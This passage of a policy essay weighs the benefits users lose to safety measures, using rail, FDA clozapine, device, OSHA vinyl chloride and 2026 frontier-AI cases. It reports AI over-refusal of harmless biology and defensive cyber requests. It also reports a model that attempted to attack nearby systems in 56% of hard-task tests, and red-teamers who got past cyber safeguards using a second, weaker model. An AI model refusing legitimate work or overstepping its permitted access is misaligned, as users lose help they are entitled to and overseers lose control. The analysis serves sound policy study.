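The fourth arrangement would do the most to include over-refusal in the calculation. A hospital might test a model every month on 1,000 harmless medical questions and receive a refund if the model refused more than 20. Each refund would be the developer's own cost, like compensation paid to a passenger, and would give the developer a reason to make its filter more precise.

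Because developers write their own contracts, a developer could promise customers £100 for every wrongful refusal and make almost any filter look grossly disproportionate. An inspector would therefore have to check whether the refunds reflected what customers lost. Free users have no contract under which to claim a refund. A regulator could order the developer to compensate them, but someone would first have to decide how much an unanswered question was worth.

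## Medicines and devices whose lost benefits are weighed against harm

Medicines regulators routinely judge how much a lost benefit matters, usually without putting a price on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a benefit-risk assessment before a company can sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA accepts a drug's risks only because patients stand to benefit, whereas British railway inspectors ignored most of what passengers lost because of a safeguard.

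According to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), all drugs can have adverse effects, so a company demonstrates that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks when patients use it as labelled. A cancer drug can therefore be considered safe despite severe side effects that would make a hay fever tablet unsafe. FDA has no equivalent of the disproportion factor, and it accepts that the assessment is partly subjective.

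FDA says it may consider factors such as the severity of the disease, the other treatments available, how long the benefit lasts and whether doctors can spot a side effect in time. None of these is a cost to the maker. Weighing benefits this way could reverse the result in the earlier nerve agent example, where HSE would compare the developer's £2m cost with the £1m of harm prevented and require the filter. A regulator that followed FDA's approach would compare the £15m of benefits lost to users with the £1m and probably reject the filter.

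The maker's costs can still matter indirectly. If a safety programme is so expensive that the company stops selling the drug, patients lose all of its benefit.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on what alternatives are available. FDA may accept a greater risk from a drug for a serious disease that has no other treatment, and it tolerates less risk from preventive medicines, which healthy people may take. By the same reasoning, refusing to answer a question about pesticides matters little if the answer is on the product label, and much more if the user had no other source of help.

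The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms across all the patients who would take it. It will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good overall, even if some patients want it and would accept the danger. The company's best response is often to identify the patients who would benefit most and ask for approval for them alone.

### A drug that patients asked to have back

Alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, left the US market in 2000 after reports of serious bowel injuries. It returned in 2002, with restrictions, after patients asked for it. The syndrome is rarely dangerous, so these patients were willing to risk serious injury for relief from their symptoms. A regulator that counted only injuries and deaths would have had no reason to allow the drug back.

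Restrictions on a drug's use can change the result of its benefit-risk assessment. Suppose a drug seriously injures 1 in 1,000 people who take it, and 1,000 people with disabling symptoms and 9,000 with mild ones want it. If they all take it, it will seriously injure about ten people, about nine of whom had little to gain. If only those with disabling symptoms can take it, it will seriously injure about one person and still provide most of the important benefit.

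Requests from patients are evidence of a loss, but they are a biased sample, because people whom a drug helped have a strong reason to write to the regulator and people whom it killed cannot. The requests also don't show how many others would make the same choice.

### What clozapine could do for patients, and to them

The evidence on clozapine is much fuller because FDA studied both the drug and its safeguard. The drug treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in the white blood cells that fight infection, which can lead to fatal infections.

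FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, describes two trials that supported approval. The first enrolled patients who had already failed to respond to at least three drugs. Within six weeks, 30% responded to clozapine and 4% to another antipsychotic. The second trial randomly assigned 956 people at high risk of suicide to clozapine or olanzapine, a newer drug. Over two years, the probability of a serious suicide attempt, or of emergency hospital care to prevent one, was 24% on clozapine and 32% on olanzapine. No other drug has US approval for treating patients like those in the first trial or for reducing the risk of suicidal behavior studied in the second.

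The danger depends heavily on whether patients have regular blood tests, which let a doctor stop the drug before an infection takes hold. In *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), Farchione and other FDA officials presented the only study of patients who went without regular tests, from Finland in 1977. It found 16 cases, 7 of them fatal, and a rate of about 2.6 cases for every 100 patients treated for a year, or roughly 110 deaths per 10,000 patients a year. In 13 studies of patients who had regular tests, about 1% developed the condition and no more than 6% of those died, or at most 6 deaths per 10,000 patients. The comparison is rough, since the Finnish figure comes from seven deaths almost fifty years ago, but the gap is so wide that the tests almost certainly save lives.

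If 1,000 patients like those in the suicide trial took clozapine instead of olanzapine, about 80 fewer would attempt suicide or have an emergency admission. About ten would develop severe neutropenia, and with regular tests, probably at most one of them would die.

### A safeguard on top of the blood tests

From 1989, the FDA required both blood tests and proof that they had been done. The version in force from 2015 was a type of programme called a REMS, which required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and to enrol each patient in a register. Patients had blood tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the rest of the first year and monthly after that. Doctors reported the results, and pharmacists needed authorisation from the system before dispensing more tablets.

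The system never worked as FDA intended. Farchione and the other officials described technical failures after six registers were merged into one in 2015, and again in 2021, when everyone had to enrol again because of incomplete data, and callers faced long waits. Both times, patients had trouble getting clozapine, and FDA responded by not enforcing some of the rules. Suddenly stopping treatment is dangerous for someone with severe schizophrenia, so the safeguard was endangering the patients it was meant to protect.

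FDA had several kinds of evidence about what patients lost, or would have lost if it had enforced every rule.

| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' estimate, 2016 | 52% of patients would not get clozapine if the system demanded a current blood test each time | The companies sold the drug and were responsible for the faulty system |
| Count of exceptions | 64,208 patients got clozapine although they had not met every condition | Some doctors would have sent the missing paperwork if they had no other choice |
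| Survey of 196 physicians | 60% said the requirements had often delayed treatment | Only 26% of those approached replied |
| Prescription records | Just under 148,000 patients in 2023, when 814,000 to 1.2 million people may have had schizophrenia that resists other drugs | Other obstacles also keep people off clozapine |

FDA had first told its advisers that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) dropped that estimate and reported only that the exceptions had helped 64,208 patients. The new number is larger but is weaker evidence of the harm full enforcement would have caused, because nobody knows how many of those patients would have gone without clozapine, or for how long.

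The programme is also only one reason why people who might benefit from clozapine don't take it. FDA pointed out that the drug doesn't suit every patient and some doctors are wary of its other side effects. Patients also struggle to find a psychiatrist or pay for care. In the physicians' survey, 34% said insurance problems had often caused delays. These obstacles would remain if the programme ended.

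### Why FDA ended the programme

FDA could not tell whether the programme had reduced harm. In two large studies of insurance claims, new patients had a median of 2.1 and 3.1 blood tests a month in the first six months, when the label called for about four. FDA still found very few deaths, which suggests that not every patient needed the full schedule. The programme may nonetheless have reduced harm, since an estimated 65% to 75% of patients were still taking part and some doctors may have ordered tests only because of it.

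On 19 November 2024 the advisers voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require reporting blood tests through the programme, and 14 to 1 that it did not require the programme's compulsory education. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records that the majority thought the rules obstructed access without adding much safety. The advisers had heard from 29 public speakers, including patients' groups, carers and psychiatrists. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, hoped for better ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach".

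Some members expected doctors to order fewer blood tests without the programme, and accepted this. They thought a doctor could reasonably let a test lapse if the alternative was leaving severe schizophrenia untreated. They were weighing one danger to a patient directly against another, with no cost to the maker on either side.

The member who voted to keep reporting proposed a narrower safeguard, limited to the first 18 weeks and with an exception for patients who would otherwise get no treatment. Good evidence supported this proposal. In a study of 6,488 patients in the US veterans' health system, doctors' records confirmed 25 cases of severe neutropenia, 16 in the first six months and five after more than two years. A temporary rule would have covered most of the danger with a small fraction of the paperwork. But it would still have depended on a system that had failed twice, which may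 be why the other members preferred to end reporting.

From 24 February 2025, FDA no longer expected doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the clozapine safety programme, according to its *Information on Clozapine*, and it formally removed the programme on 13 June. In its explanation that August, FDA (2025) said that the risk of severe neutropenia remained and that doctors should keep testing patients' blood. But it judged that doctors understood the risk better than in 1989, and that the drug's label and a new guide for patients were enough to control it. FDA expected the change to improve access to clozapine and reduce work for the health system, but didn't mention savings to the drug's makers.

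Patients needed the clozapine programme less because medical training and ordinary practice had caught up with it, while the drug's harm and benefit had changed little. The railways' cheaper warning system had similarly weakened the case for full train protection.

The *Edwards* test could have led to a different decision. FDA asked whether the programme was still necessary for clozapine's benefits to outweigh the risk. Under *Edwards*, the duty-holder would have had to prove gross disproportion, which would have been difficult when nobody knew how much the programme improved safety. HSE's rule on transferred risk might have helped the duty-holder, because relapse and suicide are harms to health, not inconveniences.

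### When device makers may rely on benefits

The approach to medical devices is closer to British safety law. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, the maker must first reduce the risk. It may weigh the device's benefits only against a risk that is still unacceptable and that it cannot practicably reduce further.

Suppose people with diabetes can accidentally give themselves ten times the right dose with an insulin pump by pressing a key twice. A screen that asks them to confirm large doses would prevent most of these mistakes. The maker has to add the screen and any other practicable safeguard, even though the pump already greatly improves its users' lives. It may use those benefits to justify the remaining risk only if that risk is still unacceptable after the safeguards are added.

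Military aviation in Britain follows the same order. In both systems, benefits help decide whether people may use the product, not whether the maker must fit a safeguard. The word "practicably" leaves some room for argument. A safeguard that stopped the pump from delivering insulin would hardly be practicable, for much the same reason that the mine engineer in *Coltness* could not work with a guard over the gears. It is less clear what a maker should do about a safeguard that made the pump slow and tiresome to use.

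### Asking patients what risk they would accept

FDA's device reviewers have their own guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), first issued in 2012. Infection Control Today reported at the time that the factors included the size, probability and duration of each benefit and risk, the alternatives, patients' tolerance for risk and the value they place on treatment. FDA finalised a revised version in 2016, on the same day as separate guidance on evidence of patients' preferences (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Finalizes Two Medical Device Guidelines*).

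A preference study measures the trade-offs patients are willing to make. The FDA sponsored one on obesity devices, which Ho and colleagues published in 2015. In a hypothetical study, researchers ask people with arthritis to choose between two drugs. The first relieves pain in 40% of patients and causes serious bleeding in 1 in 1,000, while the second relieves pain in 50% and causes serious bleeding in 3 in 1,000. If the group splits evenly, its members on average consider the extra 10 percentage points of relief worth about 2 more serious bleeds per 1,000 patients. By offering many such choices with different numbers, researchers can estimate how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

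Patient preference studies are better evidence than letters from patients, provided that the sample is good. FDA wants the sample to be broad and representative, and it wants researchers to decide in advance how they will analyse the answers. It considers these studies most useful when the risks are serious, when patients differ widely in what they want, or when patients are likely to disagree with their doctors. A favourable preference study can't justify approving a drug that doesn't work.

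FDA also says that evidence from patients can cover the burden of safeguards, which makes the method suitable for some AI restrictions. For example, the shopping model discussed earlier asks its user to confirm every purchase. Researchers could offer users a choice between confirming all their purchases and accepting a wrong one occasionally. If most would accept one wrong purchase in 500 to avoid confirming the other 499, the developer would have evidence that users lose more from confirmation than they gain. The users would be choosing for themselves, because they would bear both the nuisance of confirming and the wrong purchases.

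### What AI regulators could borrow

FDA approves a drug for a stated use in a stated group of patients, and assesses its benefits and risks for that use. This would work for specialised AI products. The developer of a model that reads chest scans could state which scans and which hospitals it is for, and show that it helps there. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no intended population. A label also doesn't control what people do. Doctors prescribe drugs for uses that FDA has not approved, but they have medical training, whereas people put questions to an AI model directly, without going through anyone with similar training.

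Restricted access is easier to apply to AI, and some developers already limit certain functions to approved users. Clozapine shows what can go wrong when the check breaks down, but it also offers a partial remedy. From 2021, a pharmacist could supply clozapine despite an overdue form if the patient had a recent blood test, up to three times a year for each outpatient. An AI developer could likewise let a toxicologist keep her access for a few days after her approval lapsed. By counting such exceptions, as FDA did, the developer could record how often its check would have locked out legitimate users.

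Trials could help developers measure forgone user benefit. Both clozapine trials compared it with another drug, so they showed what patients would lose if they had to take the alternative. A developer could randomly assign chemistry teachers to a filtered or an unfiltered model, let both groups use textbooks and search engines, and measure how much more the unfiltered group got done. If the filter covered nerve agents, the developer would have to choose the teachers carefully. The FDA requires substantial evidence that a drug works before it counts the benefit. If a regulator required the same of AI developers, they would probably have to scale back many of their claims about lost capability.

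FDA also revisits its decisions. When it approved clozapine in 1989, it required weekly blood tests for as long as patients took the drug. It relaxed the schedule in 1998 and again in 2005, and the programme lasted until 2025. An AI safeguard would need much faster review, since models go through many generations in 36 years. Evidence about the safeguard would also go out of date sooner. FDA could use 20 years of records because clozapine had not changed, but a new model may have new abilities, and attackers learn to get around old filters.

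Applying FDA's question about necessity to general-purpose models would be dangerous. If a model brings its users £5bn of benefits a year and its misuse does £100m of harm, the benefits outweigh the harm by fifty to one without any filter, so no filter is necessary to make the balance favourable. On that reasoning, a developer could refuse to install a £1m filter that would prevent £90m of the harm. Drugs raise this problem less often because each indication is narrow. A regulator could avoid the problem by assessing each dangerous function separately, or by following ISO 14971 and requiring practicable safeguards before considering benefits.

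### When someone else runs the risk

A patient who takes clozapine receives both its benefits and its risks. She can refuse the drug, ask for more frequent tests or stop if it doesn't help. When the FDA adds up benefits and harms across a group of patients, the total roughly describes the trade-off each of them faces, so if it is favourable, most of them have a reason to accept the drug.

With AI misuse, the people who benefit and the people who are harmed are often different. The same model might answer a chemistry student's questions and help someone else make a nerve agent that poisons a stranger on a train. The student's benefit gives the stranger no reason to accept that risk, and nobody asks for his consent. If the total benefits exceed the total harms, that shows only that users gain more than victims lose. This may still be a reason to allow the model, but it is a weaker one than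 a patient's willingness to take a risk for her own sake.

In some cases, FDA also considers a drug's effects on people other than the patient. When it assesses drugs for infectious diseases, including vaccines, it considers the danger of spreading disease. For addictive painkillers such as opioids, it considers misuse, accidental exposure and overdose among "both patients and others".

Vaccines are relevant here mainly because they also benefit people who don't take them. A healthy person accepts a sore arm and a very small chance of something worse partly to protect neighbours who might catch the disease from her. Similarly, when a doctor uses an AI model to read trial results faster, patients who never use the model benefit. The comparison supports counting benefits to third parties, but it is little help in deciding how to treat people who bear only the risk.

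Antibiotics are a closer match to AI models because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took the drugs. But almost anyone may need an antibiotic one day, so the people at risk from resistance also have a stake in access to the drugs. A victim of a nerve agent attack may have used the same AI model as the attacker to write emails, but that is a poor reason to expect her to bear the risk.

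Among medicines and devices, opioids are the closest analogy to AI misuse, because tablets prescribed for one person's pain can be stolen and taken by someone else. FDA is willing to weigh the patient's pain relief against the other person's overdose, which shows that a regulator can consider both users' benefits and harm to others. However, FDA gives no rule for how much each should count. The Ministry of Defence gives extra weight to deaths among the public, and an AI regulator would have to decide whether to do the same.

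The FDA also has records of how often opioids kill people. No AI regulator has similar records for nerve agent attacks, and one attack could do more harm than years of smaller incidents. Surveys of users' preferences can't replace these records, because users would be deciding how much danger other people should face. A useful preference study of the nerve agent filter would have to include people who never use the model.

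## Frontier models released with functions restricted

In September 2026, two AI developers released powerful models but withheld some functions from most users because they could also help attackers. Anthropic released one model under two names, each with different safeguards. OpenAI released a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

The restrictions mainly affect biologists and network defenders. Like the chemistry student blocked by the nerve agent filter, a biologist who can't get help with a virus loses something so that strangers will be safer. A network defender is closer to a clozapine patient, because the tool he can't use would help him protect his network but would also help the people trying to break into it.

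### What each company withheld

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, as that version relaxes some safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The table combines details from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

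| Function withheld at launch | Who could get it | What other users got |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and searching compiled programs for flaws | Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, at first only on weaker models | Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model |
| Fable 5.1: professional biology research and drug development | Members of Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Opus 5 |
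| Astra: advanced cyber work, such as writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real | A small group of testers, with other defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue | Secure code review and patching |

Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity functions depend partly on the form of the program. The model will look for flaws in source code, which people write and read, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic regards searching compiled programs as more commonly an attacker's technique, though it accepts that some people do it for innocent reasons. For example, a hospital that buys software to run its scanners may have only the compiled version, so its security team can't use Fable 5.1 to check it for flaws.

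Vetted access was narrow at first. In September, the life sciences programme had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A British hospital could not use it, even if its staff were trustworthy. Anthropic offered scientists a special plan at about the same time, but biologists and chemists could still use only its Opus models.

Anthropic also provides some of the withheld benefit without providing the model itself. Claude Security, a product for its business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. This keeps much of the useful function without giving customers a general tool for attacking other people's software. However, volunteers who maintain free software are unlikely to have the business subscription it requires.

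By late November 2026, Anthropic had released successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, divided in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for advanced functions on Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and two less capable models. The same page mentions an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI may also have moved to separate versions.

### How much the fallback model gives back

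When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an Opus model. The forgone user benefit is then only the difference in value between the two models' answers.

For cybersecurity, that difference depends on the task. Anthropic tested the models on known crashes in an old version of Firefox. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned them into full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, and Opus 5 did so in 131. In another test, on open-source software, the two found flaws almost equally often, in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials. A defender with vetted access to Opus 5 therefore loses little if he only needs to find flaws, but more if he needs to show that an attacker could use one, for example to decide which of 200 flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

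Defenders without vetted access probably lose more. Anthropic found that, with the safeguards, Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over the older model. Most defenders also gain no advantage from it, except in permitted work such as checking source code.

This loss looks small when measured from the present situation, HSE's usual baseline, because a defender who was using Opus 4.8 in August can do at least as much in September. But attackers may improve in the meantime. Suppose a compiled program has 100 hidden flaws. An older model can find 40 of them, and a newer one can find the same 40 and 20 more. If attackers get an equally good model elsewhere while the defender has only the older one, they can find 20 flaws that the defender can't. This gap doesn't arise if nobody has a model that good, so withholding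 the newer model is much easier to defend when attackers have no good alternative.

Some users who aren't trying to do security work also lose a little capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. If the safeguards explain the whole difference, they stopped Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could have. The gap may be smaller in other work. On a set of scientific computing tasks in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

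The figures for biology are easier to misuse because they compare Mythos 5.1 with typical methods, not with Opus 5, which labs can still use. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. If a lab tested 100 designs, about 50 would work with Mythos 5.1 and 10 to 15 with typical methods, so a critic of the safeguards could claim that the lab loses at least 35 working designs. If Opus 5 produced 40 working designs (an invented figure), the lab would lose only 10.

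In another Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates worked with AI experts for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. General microbiologists did almost as well as specialists in plant disease, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic ran the exercise to find out whether the model could make up for scarce expertise, which would also help someone developing a weapon. A more impressive result therefore strengthens the case both for giving biologists access and for withholding it. But the result is weak evidence of what Fable 5.1's users lose, because Anthropic reports no comparison with teams using Opus 5.

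The size of the loss also changes quickly. In November, Anthropic published scores that included Opus 5.5, a newer model from the line it uses as a fallback:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing protein binders | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Within three months, a model from the weaker line had overtaken Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. That suggests a particular capability may not stay unavailable for long, at least for people who can get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards relaxed. But by then Mythos 5.2 was ahead again, so users without vetted access are always behind the best model. A single figure for the benefit they lose would soon be out of date.

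### Evidence from the people who lose access

Nearly all the published evidence about harm to legitimate users comes from the developers, and most of it consists of counts of interruptions. Anthropic used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive requests in a sample of cyber-related ones. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these than its predecessor, Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 did. Like the FDA's count of clozapine exceptions, these figures are weak evidence of harm because they don't show how many defenders found another tool, waited for vetted access or left a flaw unfixed.

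The same system card gives a lower figure for Anthropic's consumer service, where Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which include separate systems that screen requests before the model answers. An estimate of biologists' losses based on this figure would therefore leave out the screening systems, the safeguard that affects biologists most.

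*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic released the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. People asking about their own test results or studying for an exam could end up using a weaker model. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter so that far fewer harmless questions triggered it, but still blocked professional research. The losses to students and patients before then came mostly from the filter's imprecision. A biologist working on a vaccine still loses access because her work is close to what the filter is meant to stop.

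Data retention can also burden vetted users. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A company that has promised its clients not to let anyone store their data may be unable to use the models without breaking that promise. Anthropic is developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's side, and some customers can avoid the 30-day rule until it is ready.

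Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, but it has given little idea of how much harm this could do. It expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Defenders may be wrongly placed in that group because their ordinary work looks suspicious, and they then lose more than other users do.

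One of OpenAI's checks is meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving. It monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and halts anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that uses Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI says the check can affect long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

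The benefit of that check is harder to see than its cost, because a check against a rare failure usually looks wasteful until the failure happens. OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack nearby systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A later correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, which is a reason to be careful about concluding that the check has almost nothing left to prevent.

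### What the developers say about refusing

Anthropic and OpenAI both recognise that refusals have downsides. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said that a new safeguard came "at the cost" of flagging more harmless requests during routine coding, and that it wanted defenders to be able to scan their code. OpenAI thinks advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so a refusal could reduce safety as well as convenience. Under HSE's rule on transferred risk, a developer might be able to count that loss of safety if it could show that refusing defenders left people more exposed to attack.

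Anthropic's explanation of the biology block comes closest to a comparison of sacrifices. It expected to frustrate legitimate users but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It also considered holding the whole model back until the filter was more precise, which would have delayed the release by weeks or months. If 5 in every 100 users wanted help with biology, a two-month delay would have affected all 100, while the broad filter affected 5 and still gave them answers from a weaker model. On those invented numbers, the cruder safeguard was kinder to users as a group. (Anthropic also started earning money from the other 95 sooner.)

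Comparing the broad filter with a delay shows only that Anthropic had a worse option, and it assumes Anthropic would not release the model with a weak filter. The *Edwards* test would be whether the losses from the broad filter were grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

Some safeguards may take little away from users. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If that holds up outside OpenAI's tests, part of the conflict between safety and usefulness comes from models and filters that can't tell similar requests apart. Better training would reduce that part, but developers would still have to decide how to handle requests for an exploit that a defender and an attacker would make in the same words.

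### Where the companies weigh benefits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met this level. It then released the model because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

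That test covers risk but not how much defenders would gain from the withheld functions, so its result would be the same if the safeguards took away twice as much from defenders. OpenAI considered users separately, when it chose to give testers early access and promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, works in a similar way, at least as Anthropic applied it in September. A model passes the policy's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the first threshold but judged that it had not passed the second. It described the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as "low, but still not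 negligible".

A company has no reason to accept a non-negligible risk unless it expects some benefit. The system card gives plenty of evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't state how much benefit would justify the remaining risk or how much more risk the benefit could justify. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Anthropic's decision to accept the risk was.

The EU's Code of Practice also limits the risk itself. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to show how it meets that Code and California's law. The framework's two cybersecurity levels also depend on what a model could help an attacker do.

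Benefits have much more influence on which requests the companies block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, which IT Brief lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual use means that both attackers and defenders want the function. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocks the first two groups, where it thinks the skills involved help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic weighs benefits against risks separately for each group, so the model's general usefulness can't justify allowing one dangerous function.

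The two AI companies' published release tests focus on risk, but the companies consider users' benefits when they choose precautions. British nuclear regulation does nearly the opposite. Under that approach, a developer would have a harder time defending a narrow filter by pointing to the uses biologists would lose with a broad one.

The companies give safety some extra weight. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because the model is more capable, so the safeguards block some harmless or borderline requests by design. This resembles a disproportion factor, because Anthropic accepts a larger loss to users than an even balance would require. But HSE's factors are numbers that a company and an inspector can argue about, while Anthropic doesn't say how many refusals of harmless requests it would accept to prevent one dangerous answer.

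Such a number would be hard to calculate because even experts disagree about the danger. When three chemistry specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapon, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. One of them would support a strict filter under almost any estimate of users' losses, while another might think there was little for it to prevent.

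The thresholds don't explain the restrictions very well either. OpenAI restricted Astra after placing it at the Critical level, but Anthropic restricted similar cyber functions in Mythos 5.1 even though it put that model in the lower of its two risk levels. Anthropic also restricted research biology, although it had judged that the model fell short of the second weapons threshold. A company can probably relax safeguards that its framework doesn't clearly require without breaking the framework, so user complaints are likely to matter most for those safeguards.

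The safeguards seem to work for now. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber protections and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects some attacks to get past its safeguards. A developer arguing that a restriction justifies what defenders lose would need to keep repeating such tests, because defenders would still bear that loss even if attackers found a way around the restriction.

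### A witness with something to sell

Developers know the most about what their users lose because they can see which requests their filters stop, how often a conversation moves to a weaker model and which customers complain. Before narrowing Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic rewrote its rules in detail and consulted experts inside and outside the company. A regulator without access to the blocked requests would have struggled to do the same. If the law required developers to ignore these losses, they would have less reason to look for them.

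But developers earn money when people use their models, so safeguards that annoy customers are bad for business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the Fable 5.1 release could be a new approach, in which the company must address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model. Anthropic presented its more precise safeguards and a price cut as responses to customer feedback. Its concern for network defenders may be sincere, but a company that cared only about sales would have made many of the same changes.

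Anthropic and OpenAI have both also given up things that customers would probably have paid for. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without most of its biology functions, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, but it doesn't rule out commercial caution. A disaster would be very bad for business too, and the US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it made the coding safeguards stricter. It loosened the biology safeguards in August and the cyber safeguards in September.

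Sometimes a measure serves both safety and the company's own interests. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic strengthened its protection against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic reasonably calls this a safety risk because the copy may have no safeguards, but copying also helps its competitors. Because of this change, a small number of customers will eventually have to change software they built around the model. An inspector trying to isolate the cost of safety would have trouble separating the two motives.

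A developer has a reason to exaggerate users' losses if it wants to loosen a filter, and to overlook them if it wants to keep a profitable protection. An independent evaluator could check for both by examining a sample of blocked requests and deciding which were harmless. Anthropic already samples its traffic in a way that it says preserves users' privacy, but it chose the AI model that sorts the requests.

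## Forecast and actual costs of safety measures

A duty-holder often has to decide on a safeguard before anyone has used it, so the sacrifice in the gross disproportion test is usually a forecast. The duty-holder makes that forecast itself and saves money if the figure is high enough to excuse it from acting. In the United States, companies have often objected that new workplace rules would be ruinous, and researchers have later checked what some of those rules cost.

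### A billion dollars to control a gas

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, a plastic found in pipes, packaging and electrical insulation. In January 1974, the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that affects no more than 20 or 30 Americans a year.

Until April 1974, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, allowed up to 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air. It cut the limit to 50 that month. OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), issued in October, reduced it to an average of 1 part per million over a working day.

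Manufacturers had said this was impossible. Rolman (1974), in *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High*, reported that a vice president of Tenneco, one of the largest producers, expected to spend two to three years and at least $10m to reach a level five times the proposed limit. The industry also predicted that 2.2 million jobs would be lost if production shut down. In citing that figure, the industry assumed that the rule would shut production down, which was the point in dispute. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted the value of its whole service as the cost of a filter.

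OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell, also concluded that manufacturers could not keep below 1 part per million with existing technology. It estimated that compliance would cost about $1bn, covering new equipment, higher running costs and the replacement of lost production capacity, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress.

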